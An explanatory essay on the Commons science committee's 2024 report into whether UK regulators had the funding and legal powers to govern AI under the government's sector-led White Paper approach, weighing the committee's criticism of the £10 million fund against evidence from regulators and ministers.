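# Greg Clark's committee on whether UK regulators had the money and powers to govern AI

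## How the UK came to rely on existing regulators for AI

In March 2023 the UK government proposed to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through existing regulators, such as those for broadcasting, financial services and data protection, rather than create a new one. Fourteen months later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, accepted the general approach in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). But it judged that the regulators had too little money to carry it out, and asked the next government to find and publish any gaps in their legal powers.

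### The committee and its inquiry

The House of Commons checks on ministers partly through select committees, which are small groups of MPs who hold no government post. Each department has a committee that examines its spending, policies and administration, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The committee has up to 11 members, who choose a subject, gather written evidence, question witnesses and report to the House with recommendations.

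Ministers do not have to follow those recommendations. The government has undertaken to reply to each report within two months where possible, but it can reject the recommendations, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes in *Select committees* that replies often take longer. A committee can formally send for people and papers, but it cannot compel a minister to attend, and most observers accept that it has no real means of enforcing a summons on anyone else. Its influence comes from publicity and from the weight a report carries when members of rival parties agree on it.

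Clark had served in the cabinet under three prime ministers. He became chair of what was then the Science and Technology Committee in January 2020, left in July 2022 to rejoin the cabinet, and returned unopposed that October, according to *Greg Clark MP elected Chair of Science and Technology Select Committee* (2022). A Commons order reserved the post for a Conservative. At the time of the final report, the committee had six Conservative members, four from Labour and one from the Scottish National Party, so its criticism of a Conservative government's spending came from a body with a Conservative majority. The five members at the meeting that approved the report on 23 May 2024 were all Conservatives, and Stephen Metcalfe chaired in Clark's absence.

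The inquiry opened on 20 October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months before the government published its detailed plan. In a statement at the start, carried by Computer Weekly, Clark spoke of concerns about how far the existing regulatory system suited "a world of AI". Over the next 19 months the committee received more than 100 written submissions, heard 33 witnesses, and sent members to Boston, Washington and Brussels. The witnesses included AI researchers, executives from Google and Microsoft, the head of the actors' union Equity, a London science teacher and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence.

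Two of the committee's nine hearings mattered most on the question of regulators' capacity. On 25 October 2023 the committee questioned senior figures from four of the main regulators, and on 13 December it questioned Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, and the top civil servant in her department. It had published an interim report on 31 August, between the spring and autumn hearings, listing twelve challenges of AI governance, from biased data to the possible threat to human existence.

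Clark at first doubted whether the government should rely on existing regulators, but by the end he agreed that it should. "It is right to work through existing regulators," he said in the committee's news release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He still worried about whether those regulators had the resources and legal powers to do the work.

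### The White Paper and its five principles

The committee examined a plan that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). This was a White Paper, a formal statement of government policy, on which DSIT invited comments. DSIT started from the view that the danger of an AI system depends on what people use it for. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, and a regulator that already knows medicine is better placed to judge the second case than a general AI office would be. DSIT therefore proposed to regulate uses of AI sector by sector, rather than write rules for the technology itself.

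To keep the sectors consistent, DSIT set out five principles for all of them:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the use
- fairness
- accountability and governance, so that someone answers for what a system does
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful outcome and seek a remedy

Each regulator was to interpret the principles for its own field and apply them using the powers Parliament had already given it. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, revised its guidance on AI and data protection to cover fairness. The principles did not bind companies directly, but a company that broke data protection law would still face enforcement under that law. The principles could shape how a regulator used its existing powers, but they gave it no new powers to address AI risks that the existing ones did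 not cover.

DSIT also chose not to put the principles into law at first, so a regulator that neglected them would not be breaking a statutory duty. In the White Paper, ministers said they expected to legislate, after an initial period and when parliamentary time allowed, for a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Such a duty requires a public body to consider something properly when it makes decisions, but leaves the decision to that body. DSIT thought the duty would strengthen regulators' mandate while keeping their flexibility, but said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles effectively without it.

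One AI product might fall under several regulators and another under none, so DSIT added central support functions inside government. Officials there would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps, evaluate whether the arrangement was working, support trial schemes for new products and track compatibility with other countries' rules. They would advise and coordinate, while the regulators kept responsibility for enforcement.

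The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a single law across all sectors that sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and sets separate requirements for general-purpose models. The British sector-led approach depends much more on how well equipped each regulator is, because regulators have no general AI law to rely on.

### Four regulators and the money behind them

Four regulators recur throughout the argument:

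- Ofcom regulates communications. By Ofcom's own account its field takes in fixed-line and mobile telecoms, television and radio, video-on-demand and online services; it also oversees post.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) promotes competitive markets and acts against companies that abuse their market power.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of financial firms and markets.
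- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including where AI systems process personal data.

The four regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which its chief executive, Kate Jones, described to the committee as "connective tissue". The forum has no sector of its own to regulate, but it runs joint projects, including the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service for businesses whose new products fall under more than one regulator. In a similar arrangement for health, the medicines regulator, the care inspectorate and two other national bodies jointly tell developers which rules apply to AI in health and social care.

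Fees from the regulated industries fund much of British regulation, which complicates requests to give regulators more money. The FCA gets its entire budget from fees paid by the firms it regulates. The ICO gets both fees and grant-in-aid, which is money the government pays to a public body towards its running costs.

Ofcom gets most of its income from companies, charging each according to its revenue and the amount of work Ofcom does in its sector (Ofcom, 2024). But ministers cap Ofcom's total spending through the Government Spending Review, the Treasury's periodic settlement of public budgets. Ofcom therefore cannot bill industry for a large new programme of AI work unless it has room under the cap, even though taxpayers would not be paying for it.

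A regulator can also take on new duties before the fees meant to fund them begin. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, technology companies are to pay for Ofcom's online safety work through fees based on their worldwide revenue, as the technology law body SCL explains in *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). Until that system was running, Ofcom had to use other income. In 2023/24 it kept £126.7 million of its receipts from radio spectrum licences, according to its *Section 400 licence fees and penalties accounts 2023 2024*, and spent the money mainly on spectrum management, telecoms security and early online safety work. Parliament had therefore already accepted that large technology companies should pay for their own supervision in one part of the digital economy. None of these arrangements included a charge on companies for developing AI as such.

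### The package of 6 February 2024

On 6 February 2024, DSIT responded to comments on its White Paper in a document with the same main title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It retained the five principles without putting them in statute, but promised to review that choice. It also acknowledged that while some regulators had put the right expertise in place, "others are less prepared".

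The government's remedy was £10 million to "jumpstart regulators' AI capabilities". Regulators were to use the money for research and practical tools to deal with AI risks and opportunities, working together where their fields overlapped. In its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the government gave the example of new technical tools for examining AI systems. DSIT did not say that day how much each regulator would get, but it planned to work with them over the following months to identify the most promising uses. It did not present the money as a permanent increase in any regulator's budget. Pay was a separate obstacle to hiring specialists, and the government said it would explore options such as more flexibility over salaries and conditions.

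Ministers announced the £10 million as part of "over £100 million" for AI innovation and regulation. In her statement to the Commons, Donelan (2024) listed £80 million for nine research hubs, £9 million for a partnership with the United States on responsible AI, and £2 million for arts and humanities research into what responsible AI means in fields such as education and policing. With the regulators' £10 million, that comes to £101 million. The regulators' share was about a tenth of the total, and the rest was research funding. The government had separately invested £100 million in the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models and has no regulatory powers.

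DSIT had already recruited a central team from data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks that cut across sectors, and it planned to consult on a register of those risks for regulators and departments to share. It also promised to review possible gaps in regulators' powers and remits with departments and regulators. The government planned to set up a steering committee by spring 2024 so that officials and key regulators could exchange knowledge and coordinate their work. In late May, Clark's committee still described it as a body the government "will establish".

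The government had also written to 14 regulators, asking each to publish its approach to AI by 30 April. Besides the four in the DRCF, they included the Bank of England, the medicines and energy regulators, the nuclear safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, the exams regulator Ofqual and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. DSIT encouraged them to describe the AI risks in their fields, the steps they were taking under the White Paper and their plans for the next 12 months. It also asked them to compare their current capability with what they thought they needed. That last request matters for the funding dispute because it invited regulators to report any shortfall publicly, less than three months after ministers had settled on £10 million.

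### An election ends the committee's work

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called a general election on 22 May 2024. Commons committees can still agree reports in the few days before Parliament closes, but a draft they have not agreed by then stays unpublished until after the election, when a new committee may or may not take it up. The committee approved its final report on 23 May and published it on 28 May. Parliament dissolved two days later, as the publishers' trade body PPA noted in *New report* (2024), and the committee ceased to exist. Clark did not stand for re-election.

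The members had expected the election and addressed their recommendations to whoever governed after it. But the people who had gathered the evidence would not be there to question ministers about the government's reply. Labour won in July, and a new House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, with a new chair, formed that autumn. It published the reply in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report.

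## The committee's case that regulators lacked money and powers

In its final report, the committee argued that the White Paper's policy depended on existing regulators' legal powers, ability to work together and resources, because they would have to put its principles into practice. The committee saw problems in all three areas and had raised some of them the previous summer.

### What the interim report asked for

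In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee called the sector-led approach a sensible starting point, partly because new regulators take a long time to set up. But ministers had already admitted in the White Paper that some regulators had limited capacity and limited access to AI expertise, which could lead to inconsistent enforcement. They planned to assess within six months whether key regulators could apply the principles.

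Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the committee that regulators were still working out what technical skills they needed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, argued that people would trust AI more if capable regulators oversaw it, and that this oversight was worth paying for.

The committee recommended a regulatory gap analysis covering regulators' resources, capacity and powers. It also wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session due to begin in November 2023. That session would be the last before a general election, and the committee thought a law left until after the election was unlikely to pass before late 2025. By then companies might have adopted the EU's AI Act as their standard, and it would be hard to replace with British rules.

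Ministers did not introduce the bill. The review DSIT promised in February 2024 was also narrower than the committee had asked for, because it covered regulators' powers and remits but not their resources.

### Clark's change of tone

Clark's first response was favourable. In a statement that the committee published as *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, he said he was pleased that the review would go ahead. He noted that the policy relied heavily on regulators' capacity, but did not mention the £10 million. He also did not criticise the sum in the remarks that PoliticsHome quoted that week in *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*. He credited ministers with acting on the committee's advice about regulators' capabilities. He said legislation would become more urgent if companies defied regulators or if "some gap in regulatory powers" emerged, and he expected DSIT's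 central team to watch for that.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, was harsher. He told PoliticsHome that the whole £100 million package was "a drop in the ocean" and that regulators had "no teeth". Tarran (2024) asked in *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* whether the regulators' share would satisfy critics who thought the government had been too slow to equip regulators.

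By 28 May the committee was calling the same £10 million "clearly insufficient". In its news release, Clark said he was worried that regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command". Neither he nor the committee explained the change. Clark's February statement was a quick response from the chair rather than a considered committee finding, and two more official reports on regulators' resources had appeared since the announcement. Even so, it is odd that he did not object in February if the sum was so plainly inadequate.

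### Powers

The committee welcomed the government's review of regulators' powers but thought it had come too late. If officials now found that a regulator lacked a power it needed, Parliament could not grant it before the election. The committee warned that this could stop regulators from applying the principles properly and weaken the whole policy. It asked the next government to finish the review, publish the results and introduce any necessary legislation in time to pass it soon after the election. It also wanted ministers to set out the conditions under which they would legislate and report to Parliament every quarter on whether those had been met.

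In its chapter on regulators, the committee did not name any power that regulators lacked. It asked for an investigation without knowing what the investigation would find, and all four DRCF regulators had told the committee they were well placed to deal with AI.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gathered more specific evidence for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published four days before the February package, by writing to ten regulators about their readiness. It found that several lacked powers to get information from AI developers and to examine systems in use. Penalties also varied widely, so similar failures by a language model could have very different consequences in different sectors.

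The regulators also gave the peers different answers about how far along the supply chain they could act. The ICO believed it could deal with everyone from the developer of a model to the business using it, while Ofcom said it concentrated on the services built on those models. For example, if a bank's chatbot gives bad advice because of a flaw in a model the bank bought, the FCA can act against the bank but may have little power over the developer. The Lords committee recommended giving the main regulators a standard set of powers to gather information and audit AI systems, with penalties severe enough to deter serious wrongdoing.

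In some fields there may be no regulator to strengthen. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute published its own gap analysis, summarised in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The institute found that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, that coverage of education and policing is uneven, and that nobody directly regulates many activities of central government. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI screening tool would have to rely on general data protection or equality law. Lawyers working for the institute found that these laws often failed to protect people in such settings or give them a practical remedy. A larger budget for Ofcom or the FCA would not fill these gaps, so they are a stronger reason to publish a gap analysis than any the committee gave.

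### Coordination

AI can also fall within several regulators' remits at once. Suppose a lender's model rejects more women than men with the same finances. The FCA, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could each have reason to investigate, and each might assume that another was doing so. The committee feared that such overlaps would confuse consumers, companies and the regulators themselves. It wanted the government's planned steering committee to be able to guide regulators and, "where necessary", direct them. It also wanted the gap analysis to include suggestions for how regulators could run joint investigations, pass cases to each other and share more information.

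The Lords inquiry judged the pace of the existing plans "inadequate". In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, an Ofcom director told the Lords committee that it was still unclear what form the promised central support would take. The UK has about 90 regulators, and DSIT said it had 23 people on this work, with 10 evaluating risks and 13 handling analysis, coordination and delivery. Clark expressed confidence in the same central team days after the peers' criticism.

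Clark's committee wanted the steering committee to direct regulators while respecting their independence, but government representatives would sit on the steering committee. The proposal did not resolve the risk that ministers could influence a case through directions about who should handle it.

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee had just examined this problem across all regulation in *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024). The peers preferred to settle such questions through duties set out in law. They also wanted ministers to say clearly which decisions belonged to regulators, and then keep to that division. For AI, new statutory duties would require the legislation that Clark's committee had said there was no time to pass.

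### Capacity

"The AI challenge can be summed up in a single word: capacity," the committee wrote. Its main example was Ofcom, which had to implement the Online Safety Act while working out how to respond to AI across the rest of its remit. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, had told the committee that the regulator would need new resources if ministers gave it more AI work. Other regulators would have to carry out demanding investigations.

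Ofcom is an imperfect example, because technology companies were to pay for its online safety work. But it may need the same scarce specialists for online safety and AI, and hiring them takes time even with the fee income. David Mendes da Costa of Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, told the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that when a regulator's brief grows faster than its resources, some issues can become lower priorities.

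Those peers were concerned that a number of regulators seemed unable to afford their existing work, and that others had gained duties without enough money to carry them out. Clark's committee quoted this finding to support its case. It shows that regulators were under strain before AI added to their work, but it covers fields as different as water and medicines and does not separate out the cost of AI.

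The peers' evidence on pay is more directly relevant. Marcus Bokkerink, who chaired the CMA, described "a massive pay gap with the private sector" and said his biggest worry was attracting and keeping specialists. Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of Ofcom, said companies might pay more than four times what Ofcom could. Other witnesses doubted that pay was decisive. Charles Randell, a former chair of the FCA, argued that people join regulators for a sense of social purpose. Gareth Davies of the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, thought regulators sometimes overstated the need to match market salaries.

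Clark's committee also drew on the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards. In July 2023 that body asked 49 regulators how they were adapting to AI, and 25 replied. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, an update it published in March 2024, reports that some regulators said tight finances limited the speed and scale of their work. The Office of Rail and Road had made no changes, which it blamed on a lack of in-house skills and of contacts elsewhere in government.

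But 22 of the 25 regulators had made some changes or were considering them, and several were investing in their own data science teams. Most replied before the government announced the £10 million, so they could not say whether it would be enough. The survey makes it credible that some regulators were short of money, but it does not show how many or by how much.

### The comparison with Microsoft

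To show how small the £10 million was, the committee divided it equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans. Each would get about £714,000, which the committee put at 0.0085% of Microsoft's UK turnover in the year to June 2023. City AM's *Microsoft cuts UK jobs as sales near £10bn and profit surges* puts that turnover at £8.38 billion, which is consistent with the committee's percentage and means Microsoft took in £714,000 about every 45 minutes. LexBlog's *Background* lists only 13 regulators, but dividing by 13 would raise the share only to 0.0092%.

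The sum is correct, but it is poor evidence that regulators had too little money. Turnover measures what customers pay a company, which has no fixed relation to how much work it takes to regulate that company. If Microsoft doubled its sales of the same products, Ofcom would not have twice as much work to do.

Judging by press accounts of Microsoft's filings, most of the money did not come from AI either. City AM's *Microsoft's UK revenue soars on success of cloud storage services* reported that the company attributed its growth that year to demand for cloud services, and that it also sold software and hardware. The accounting year ended only seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The committee referred to the revenues of "leading AI developers" but gave a figure only for Microsoft.

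Dividing by 14 also exaggerates the contrast, because it compares a fraction of the government's money with the whole of one company's sales. The full £10 million was about 0.12% of Microsoft's UK turnover, or ten and a half hours' worth. The government had proposed joint work on practical tools, as PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* (2024) reported, rather than equal shares. The £10 million was in addition to whatever regulators were already spending on AI from their own budgets.

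The comparison does show how unequal an investigation can be. A regulator often has to test a company's technical claims, and a company of Microsoft's size can pay for many more engineers and lawyers than the regulator can. This was a practical concern in spring 2024, when UKTN's *Microsoft UK profits soar as it adds 600 staff amid AI boom* (2024) noted that the CMA was seeking views on several of Microsoft's partnerships with AI companies.

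Staff costs are a better measure of what the money could buy. Microsoft's average cost per UK employee was £183,000, according to City AM. At that rate, £714,000 would pay for about four people for a year, and the full £10 million for about 55. Regulators pay less, so they could hire more people if specialists would accept their salaries.

How much difference four more people would make depends on the regulator. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee collected staffing figures from ten regulators. The eight below were among those that ministers later asked for AI plans. The figures are rough because regulators counted their specialists in different ways.

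| Regulator | Specialist staff | Hiring plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts; no dedicated AI governance staff, but more than 20 people contributing | Recruiting |
| FCA | More than 75 data scientists; 3 people in its AI Lab | None |
| Bank of England | 82 data scientists, mostly in monetary policy and bank supervision; 1.5 posts on AI regulation | None |
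| ICO | 9 people on AI governance and many more on related issues | Under review |
| CMA | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers and 20 technologists | 11 more specialists |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 AI governance posts and 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists and 14 digital and technology posts |
| Ofqual | No AI governance specialists, but a range of data experts | Under review |
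| Equality and Human Rights Commission | No AI governance specialists or data scientists | Wanted data scientists but had little money for them |

Four more specialists would barely change Ofcom or the FCA, but they would give the Equality and Human Rights Commission its first team, and the peers expected the Commission to face growing problems with biased AI. A small fund could therefore do some good if the government gave it to the weakest regulators, though a short-term grant is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

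Other public spending is also a fairer comparison than Microsoft's sales. The Department for Education told the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that it had secured £17.2 million at the 2021 Spending Review for Ofsted to prepare for new responsibilities in supported accommodation. That was more than the government later offered 14 regulators for AI, though the AI principles did not bring a comparable legal duty. The Clark committee's own report cited a National Audit Office estimate that the government's Incubator for AI, a team building AI tools for public services, would need £101 million over five years, or about £20 million a year. The government was planning to spend about twice as much each year on that team as it had offered all the regulators together.

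These comparisons support the committee's view that the sum was small, but they cannot show how much would have been enough. The regulators' own plans might have been the best evidence on that. DSIT had published them in *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) four weeks before the final report, but in discussing resources the committee cited that page only for the number of regulators. DSIT did not say how much would be enough either when it responded on publication day. It pointed to the wider £100 million package, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* (2024), although most of that was for research.

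### More money and an industry levy

The committee asked the next government to agree further funding with regulators, "commensurate to the scale of the task", but named no figure. It also suggested considering a one-off or recurring levy on industry to supplement or replace taxpayer funding. It noted that other countries already mix the two sources. The European Medicines Agency relies on fees and the EU budget, and the US Food and Drug Administration on fees and money from Congress.

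The committee did not say which companies should pay the levy or how much. The FCA charges its fees to financial firms, so an AI developer that sells models to banks may contribute nothing to the cost of supervising how banks use them. A levy on developers would make them contribute, while a levy on every business that uses AI would spread the cost to many small firms.

A levy could also make regulators less dependent on ministers. Randell told the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that central government can in effect "starve" a regulator that cannot charge industry. Bokkerink replied that government funding did not affect the CMA's independence. The peers concluded that funding decisions inevitably affect how independently regulators can work, and asked ministers to consider letting more regulators raise their own revenue. A levy would help Ofcom, the main example Clark's committee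 gave, only if ministers also raised its spending cap.

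## The case that existing powers and funding were enough for the time being

The regulators gave the committee less alarming evidence. On 25 October 2023 it questioned senior figures from Ofcom, the CMA, the FCA and the ICO. None complained of having too few staff for their current AI work, and only the CMA, when pressed, named a power it would add to a bill then before Parliament. Seven weeks later ministers told the committee that they were already reviewing regulators' powers and saw no need to make the review formal.

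### Ofcom's staff and budget

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from October opens with Clark asking Dawes whether Ofcom felt equipped to regulate AI. She said it broadly did, because Parliament had written Ofcom's duties in technology-neutral terms. Ofcom oversees services, and its duty to protect the people who use them stays the same when companies use AI to run those services. Ofcom (2024) later gave the example of scam calls in its AI plan. AI can make these calls more convincing, but Ofcom can already instruct phone companies to block numbers because of fraud, whatever technology the fraudster uses.

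Clark then asked about staff. Dawes said Ofcom had started with a team of about 15 people working on large language models some five years earlier, and now had about 50 in data science and machine learning. Ofcom employed around 1,350 people in total, so these specialists made up just under 4% of its staff. Clark thought this a small number for one of the country's main AI regulators. Dawes replied that Ofcom had other technologists too, in fields such as age estimation and mobile networks, and could draw on academics and fellow regulators. She said 50 was not a huge number but was "enough for now".

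Dawes was more guarded about money. Ofcom had reviewed its online safety staffing closely with the Treasury and DSIT, and had about 350 people on that work. For everything else, the Treasury had capped Ofcom's budget for many years at a flat cash sum, which buys less each year as prices rise. Dawes expected the cap to create real constraints at some point. Ofcom would need new money if the government asked it to do more on AI.

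Her evidence can therefore support either side, depending on whether the White Paper gave regulators new work. Ministers could say it did not, since regulators were only applying common principles to their existing work. But the government also wanted them to analyse AI risks in their fields, publish plans and coordinate with each other, all of which takes staff time.

The witnesses were fairly optimistic about recruitment. Dawes said specialists were joining Ofcom because they cared about its mission, although cyber-security experts were hard to find. The CMA is bound by civil service pay, and Will Hayter said its budget would have to grow tenfold to match technology companies' salaries, but he thought it was "doing okay so far". Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, had built a division of about 500 people in two years, 75 of them in advanced analytics.

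### Clark's questions about deepfakes

Clark tested Dawes's confidence by asking about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images of real people. Dawes said Ofcom was working with broadcasters to stop them airing fakes by accident. When Clark asked about the millions of people who could make deepfakes at home, she replied that Ofcom had no general remit over misinformation or disinformation. The Online Safety Bill, which she expected to become law the next day, would make platforms act against foreign interference in elections. But Parliament had decided not to list disinformation as a harm that platforms must tackle, particularly for adult users.

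Clark found this hard to reconcile with Ofcom's written evidence, which had supported the government's non-statutory approach. He said a regulator that could see a problem coming but had no power to act was surely "impotent". He wanted Ofcom to tell ministers which gaps they should use the last bills before the election to fill. He feared a repeat of online harms, where companies had built up their businesses long before anyone regulated them.

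Dawes suggested they were talking at cross-purposes. Ofcom could not regulate deepfakes generally because Parliament had not given it that job, and only a new law on the subject could. Putting the five AI principles into law would not change this, because a duty to have regard to them would not extend Ofcom's powers to a fake video made by a member of the public. She could therefore support non-statutory principles and still accept that some harms might need legislation.

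A convincing fake audio clip of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, had recently circulated online. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member, asked whether anyone in the country could order social media companies to remove it. Dawes said no. A legal duty to consider the AI principles would not have changed her answer. The new online safety law would let Ofcom hold the largest platforms to their own rules on disinformation, but Ofcom would not have those tools ready before the election.

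Dawes was right that Clark had conflated two issues. Her distinction weakens the case for the statutory duty in the White Paper, at least as a remedy for deepfakes. But it does not answer his request that Ofcom say which powers were missing. If AI causes harms that no regulator is responsible for, someone has to look for them across the economy, as the committee had recommended that summer. Dawes herself said she strongly supported a government team to scan for such gaps.

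Dawes had a better answer on disinformation. Parliament had debated it for months and deliberately left a gap in the law to protect freedom of expression, and a regulator has good reason not to campaign against a decision MPs have just made. Ofcom did recommend changes to the law in other areas. Dawes pointed to a forthcoming media bill that grew out of Ofcom's work on public service broadcasting, and to research on news in social media feeds that would lead to proposals the following year. A published gap analysis could have separated deliberate omissions, such as disinformation, from problems that Parliament had never considered.

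### What the other regulators said about their powers

Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked Hayter what he would add to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which was then going through Parliament. He praised the bill, but when she pressed him, he said its powers to investigate algorithms applied to the new regime for digital markets and not to the CMA's wider competition and consumer work. The new regime was for companies with entrenched market power, so a smaller company whose algorithm misled customers would fall under the consumer rules, where the CMA would not have the same powers to examine the algorithm.

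Clark asked several times whether there were other gaps, since the CMA could still influence the bill, and complained of "a kind of sluggishness". Hayter said he was not holding anything back, and that the CMA had few complaints because it had spent years helping the government prepare the bill. But he agreed that Britain had probably regulated search and social media wrongly, because the traditional tools had not worked well in such fast-moving markets. Clark wanted gaps identified early for this reason.

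The FCA was content with its powers. Rusu cited its consumer duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and its rules making senior managers personally accountable. The FCA does not audit firms' models itself but can call for a report from an outside expert if it has concerns, so it needs fewer specialists of its own than a regulator that inspects every model.

John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told the committee that recent advances in AI had left no "regulatory lacuna" in his field. The White Paper's principles closely matched those already in data protection law, and he had recently used that law to send Snapchat a provisional notice over risks to children's privacy from its use of AI. The notice showed that his office was prepared to act on AI without waiting for new powers, though Snapchat had yet to respond, so the case had not established that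 the company broke the law.

Edwards still saw value in a gap analysis, and called a review of the whole economy "a really important task". He said the ICO had not carried one out against the White Paper, but had worked with the government on a data protection bill and would have asked for any missing powers during that work.

The regulators had reasons to reassure the MPs. A chief executive who says her organisation cannot cope invites questions about how she has run it and strengthens the case for giving the work to a new body. But she also has a reason to ask for a larger budget, and Clark had given Dawes an obvious opportunity to do so. Dawes said she did not have a major resourcing problem, which makes her evidence about Ofcom's existing work more credible.

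The regulators' statements about their powers are weaker evidence that the system as a whole had no gaps. Hayter said he could speak only for competition and consumer protection, and Edwards was describing data protection. Each could truthfully report few or no gaps in his own field while a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool still had no effective remedy. Regulators can also miss problems within their own fields. When Butler asked about facial recognition, Edwards said he knew of no one in the UK who had been detained because it misidentified them. Butler was astonished, because the committee had already received evidence on the subject, and Clark suggested that Edwards write to the committee.

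Regulators were less confident when they responded to the White Paper consultation. According to DSIT's summary, they reported differing levels of AI capability, and some wanted more staff and money for new responsibilities. They also said that some emerging risks did not fall clearly within anyone's remit. Around a third of all those who answered the question on a statutory duty wanted further, targeted legal measures, and many suggested wider powers for regulators, including powers to investigate AI.

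### The argument for continuous review

Donelan gave the ministers' case on 13 December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She confirmed that the government planned no AI bill before the next session of Parliament. Clark asked how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only created the duty on regulators that the White Paper had expected. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone. She said that passing a law took about a year on average, that the next set of AI models was due within six months, and that the government wanted to understand the risks first.

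That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules for AI models, which could be out of date before they took effect. It is less persuasive against a duty to consider five broad principles, which would not need rewriting for each new model. Donelan did not identify any harm from the duty itself. Ministers had a better defence in Dawes's evidence that the duty would not close the gaps in regulators' remits.

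Donelan also rejected a single AI regulator, which she said would duplicate much of what existing regulators do, and the committee already agreed. But coordination between existing regulators was patchy. At the October hearing Clark had compared the DRCF to a "private members club", because its four members decided who could join and the medicines regulator was not one of them. Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, said that no other regulator had applied and that the members of a larger forum would have less in common. Edwards added that regulators also worked together outside the forum.

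Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether the government had begun the gap analysis the committee had recommended. Donelan said this was a core part of the work of DSIT's central team, which was in regular contact with regulators. Clark asked whether she would publish it. She replied that the government had not done it that formally. She said AI was changing so quickly that an analysis might be "totally different" within a few months, so the government needed to review regulators' powers continually.

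Sarah Munby, the top civil servant at DSIT, said officials were systematically asking regulators about their capabilities and powers. She said a regulator might at first think it needed a new power, then decide it did not once it had built up its expertise. If officials could clearly identify "exactly the three gaps", the government would act on them, but most conversations were not producing such a clear list.

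She thought this was because British regulation usually sets outcomes rather than prescribing technology. Data protection law, for example, already requires fairness. Companies using AI need to know how to comply, and the ICO can explain this in guidance without new powers.

Clark drew on the experience of Covid to argue that systematic preparation was a good principle, because the government did not know where a threat from AI would come from. He asked whether officials could share the analysis and keep it up to date. Munby said it might at some point be appropriate to share more detail.

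Clark's proposal already dealt with the ministers' main objection. A continuous review can still produce a dated, published version every six months or year. If a regulator later decided that it did not need a power, the next version could include the change and the reason for it. Publication would also have let MPs check whether the conversations were as systematic as Munby said. There is some case for keeping early discussions private, because regulators may then be franker about their weaknesses, but that is no reason to withhold the conclusions.

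Munby's argument about outcomes is stronger, and it probably holds for much of what the FCA and ICO do. But a law that requires a fair outcome is of limited use if the regulator cannot get the information to prove a company broke it. The one gap Hayter identified, on investigating algorithms, was of this kind. The law also has to cover the harm, and not all regulators have powers like the ICO's. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) used fairness as its example of an "uneven enforcement patchwork", because the ICO, FCA and CMA could each address it in some form but Ofcom had no direct power to regulate fairness in AI.

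### How ministers defended the £10 million

When DSIT announced the £10 million in February 2024, it explained why it had chosen a fund over the White Paper's suggestion of a central pool of AI experts whom regulators could share. Most of those who responded on this point liked the idea of a pool. But regulators had told DSIT that they needed tools and skills suited to their own fields, and support that respected their independence, so it decided that a fund might work better. The money was meant particularly for regulators with less AI expertise, so Ofcom and the FCA were not the main intended beneficiaries.

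Donelan defended the £10 million before peers that afternoon. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked whether the agencies dealing with harms such as disinformation and terrorism had received larger budgets because of AI. When Donelan spoke about regulators, the £10 million and the central team, Harding said, "Forgive me, but that sounded like no, they do not have more money." Donelan replied that they had the £10 million and that many regulators had also had recent budget settlements. She said ministers would respond if the government's review found gaps that needed more money or new laws.

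Emran Mian, one of Donelan's officials, said the government had put aside £10 million "for the moment" and was ready to pay for further improvements. Donelan added that ministers wanted to find out what regulators needed before giving them "a load of cash". On this account, the £10 million was a first payment, and the fact that it would not cover the whole job did not prove complacency. It made sense to start small while nobody knew the full cost. But neither gave a date for deciding on more money or said what evidence would lead to it.

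### What the regulators' plans said

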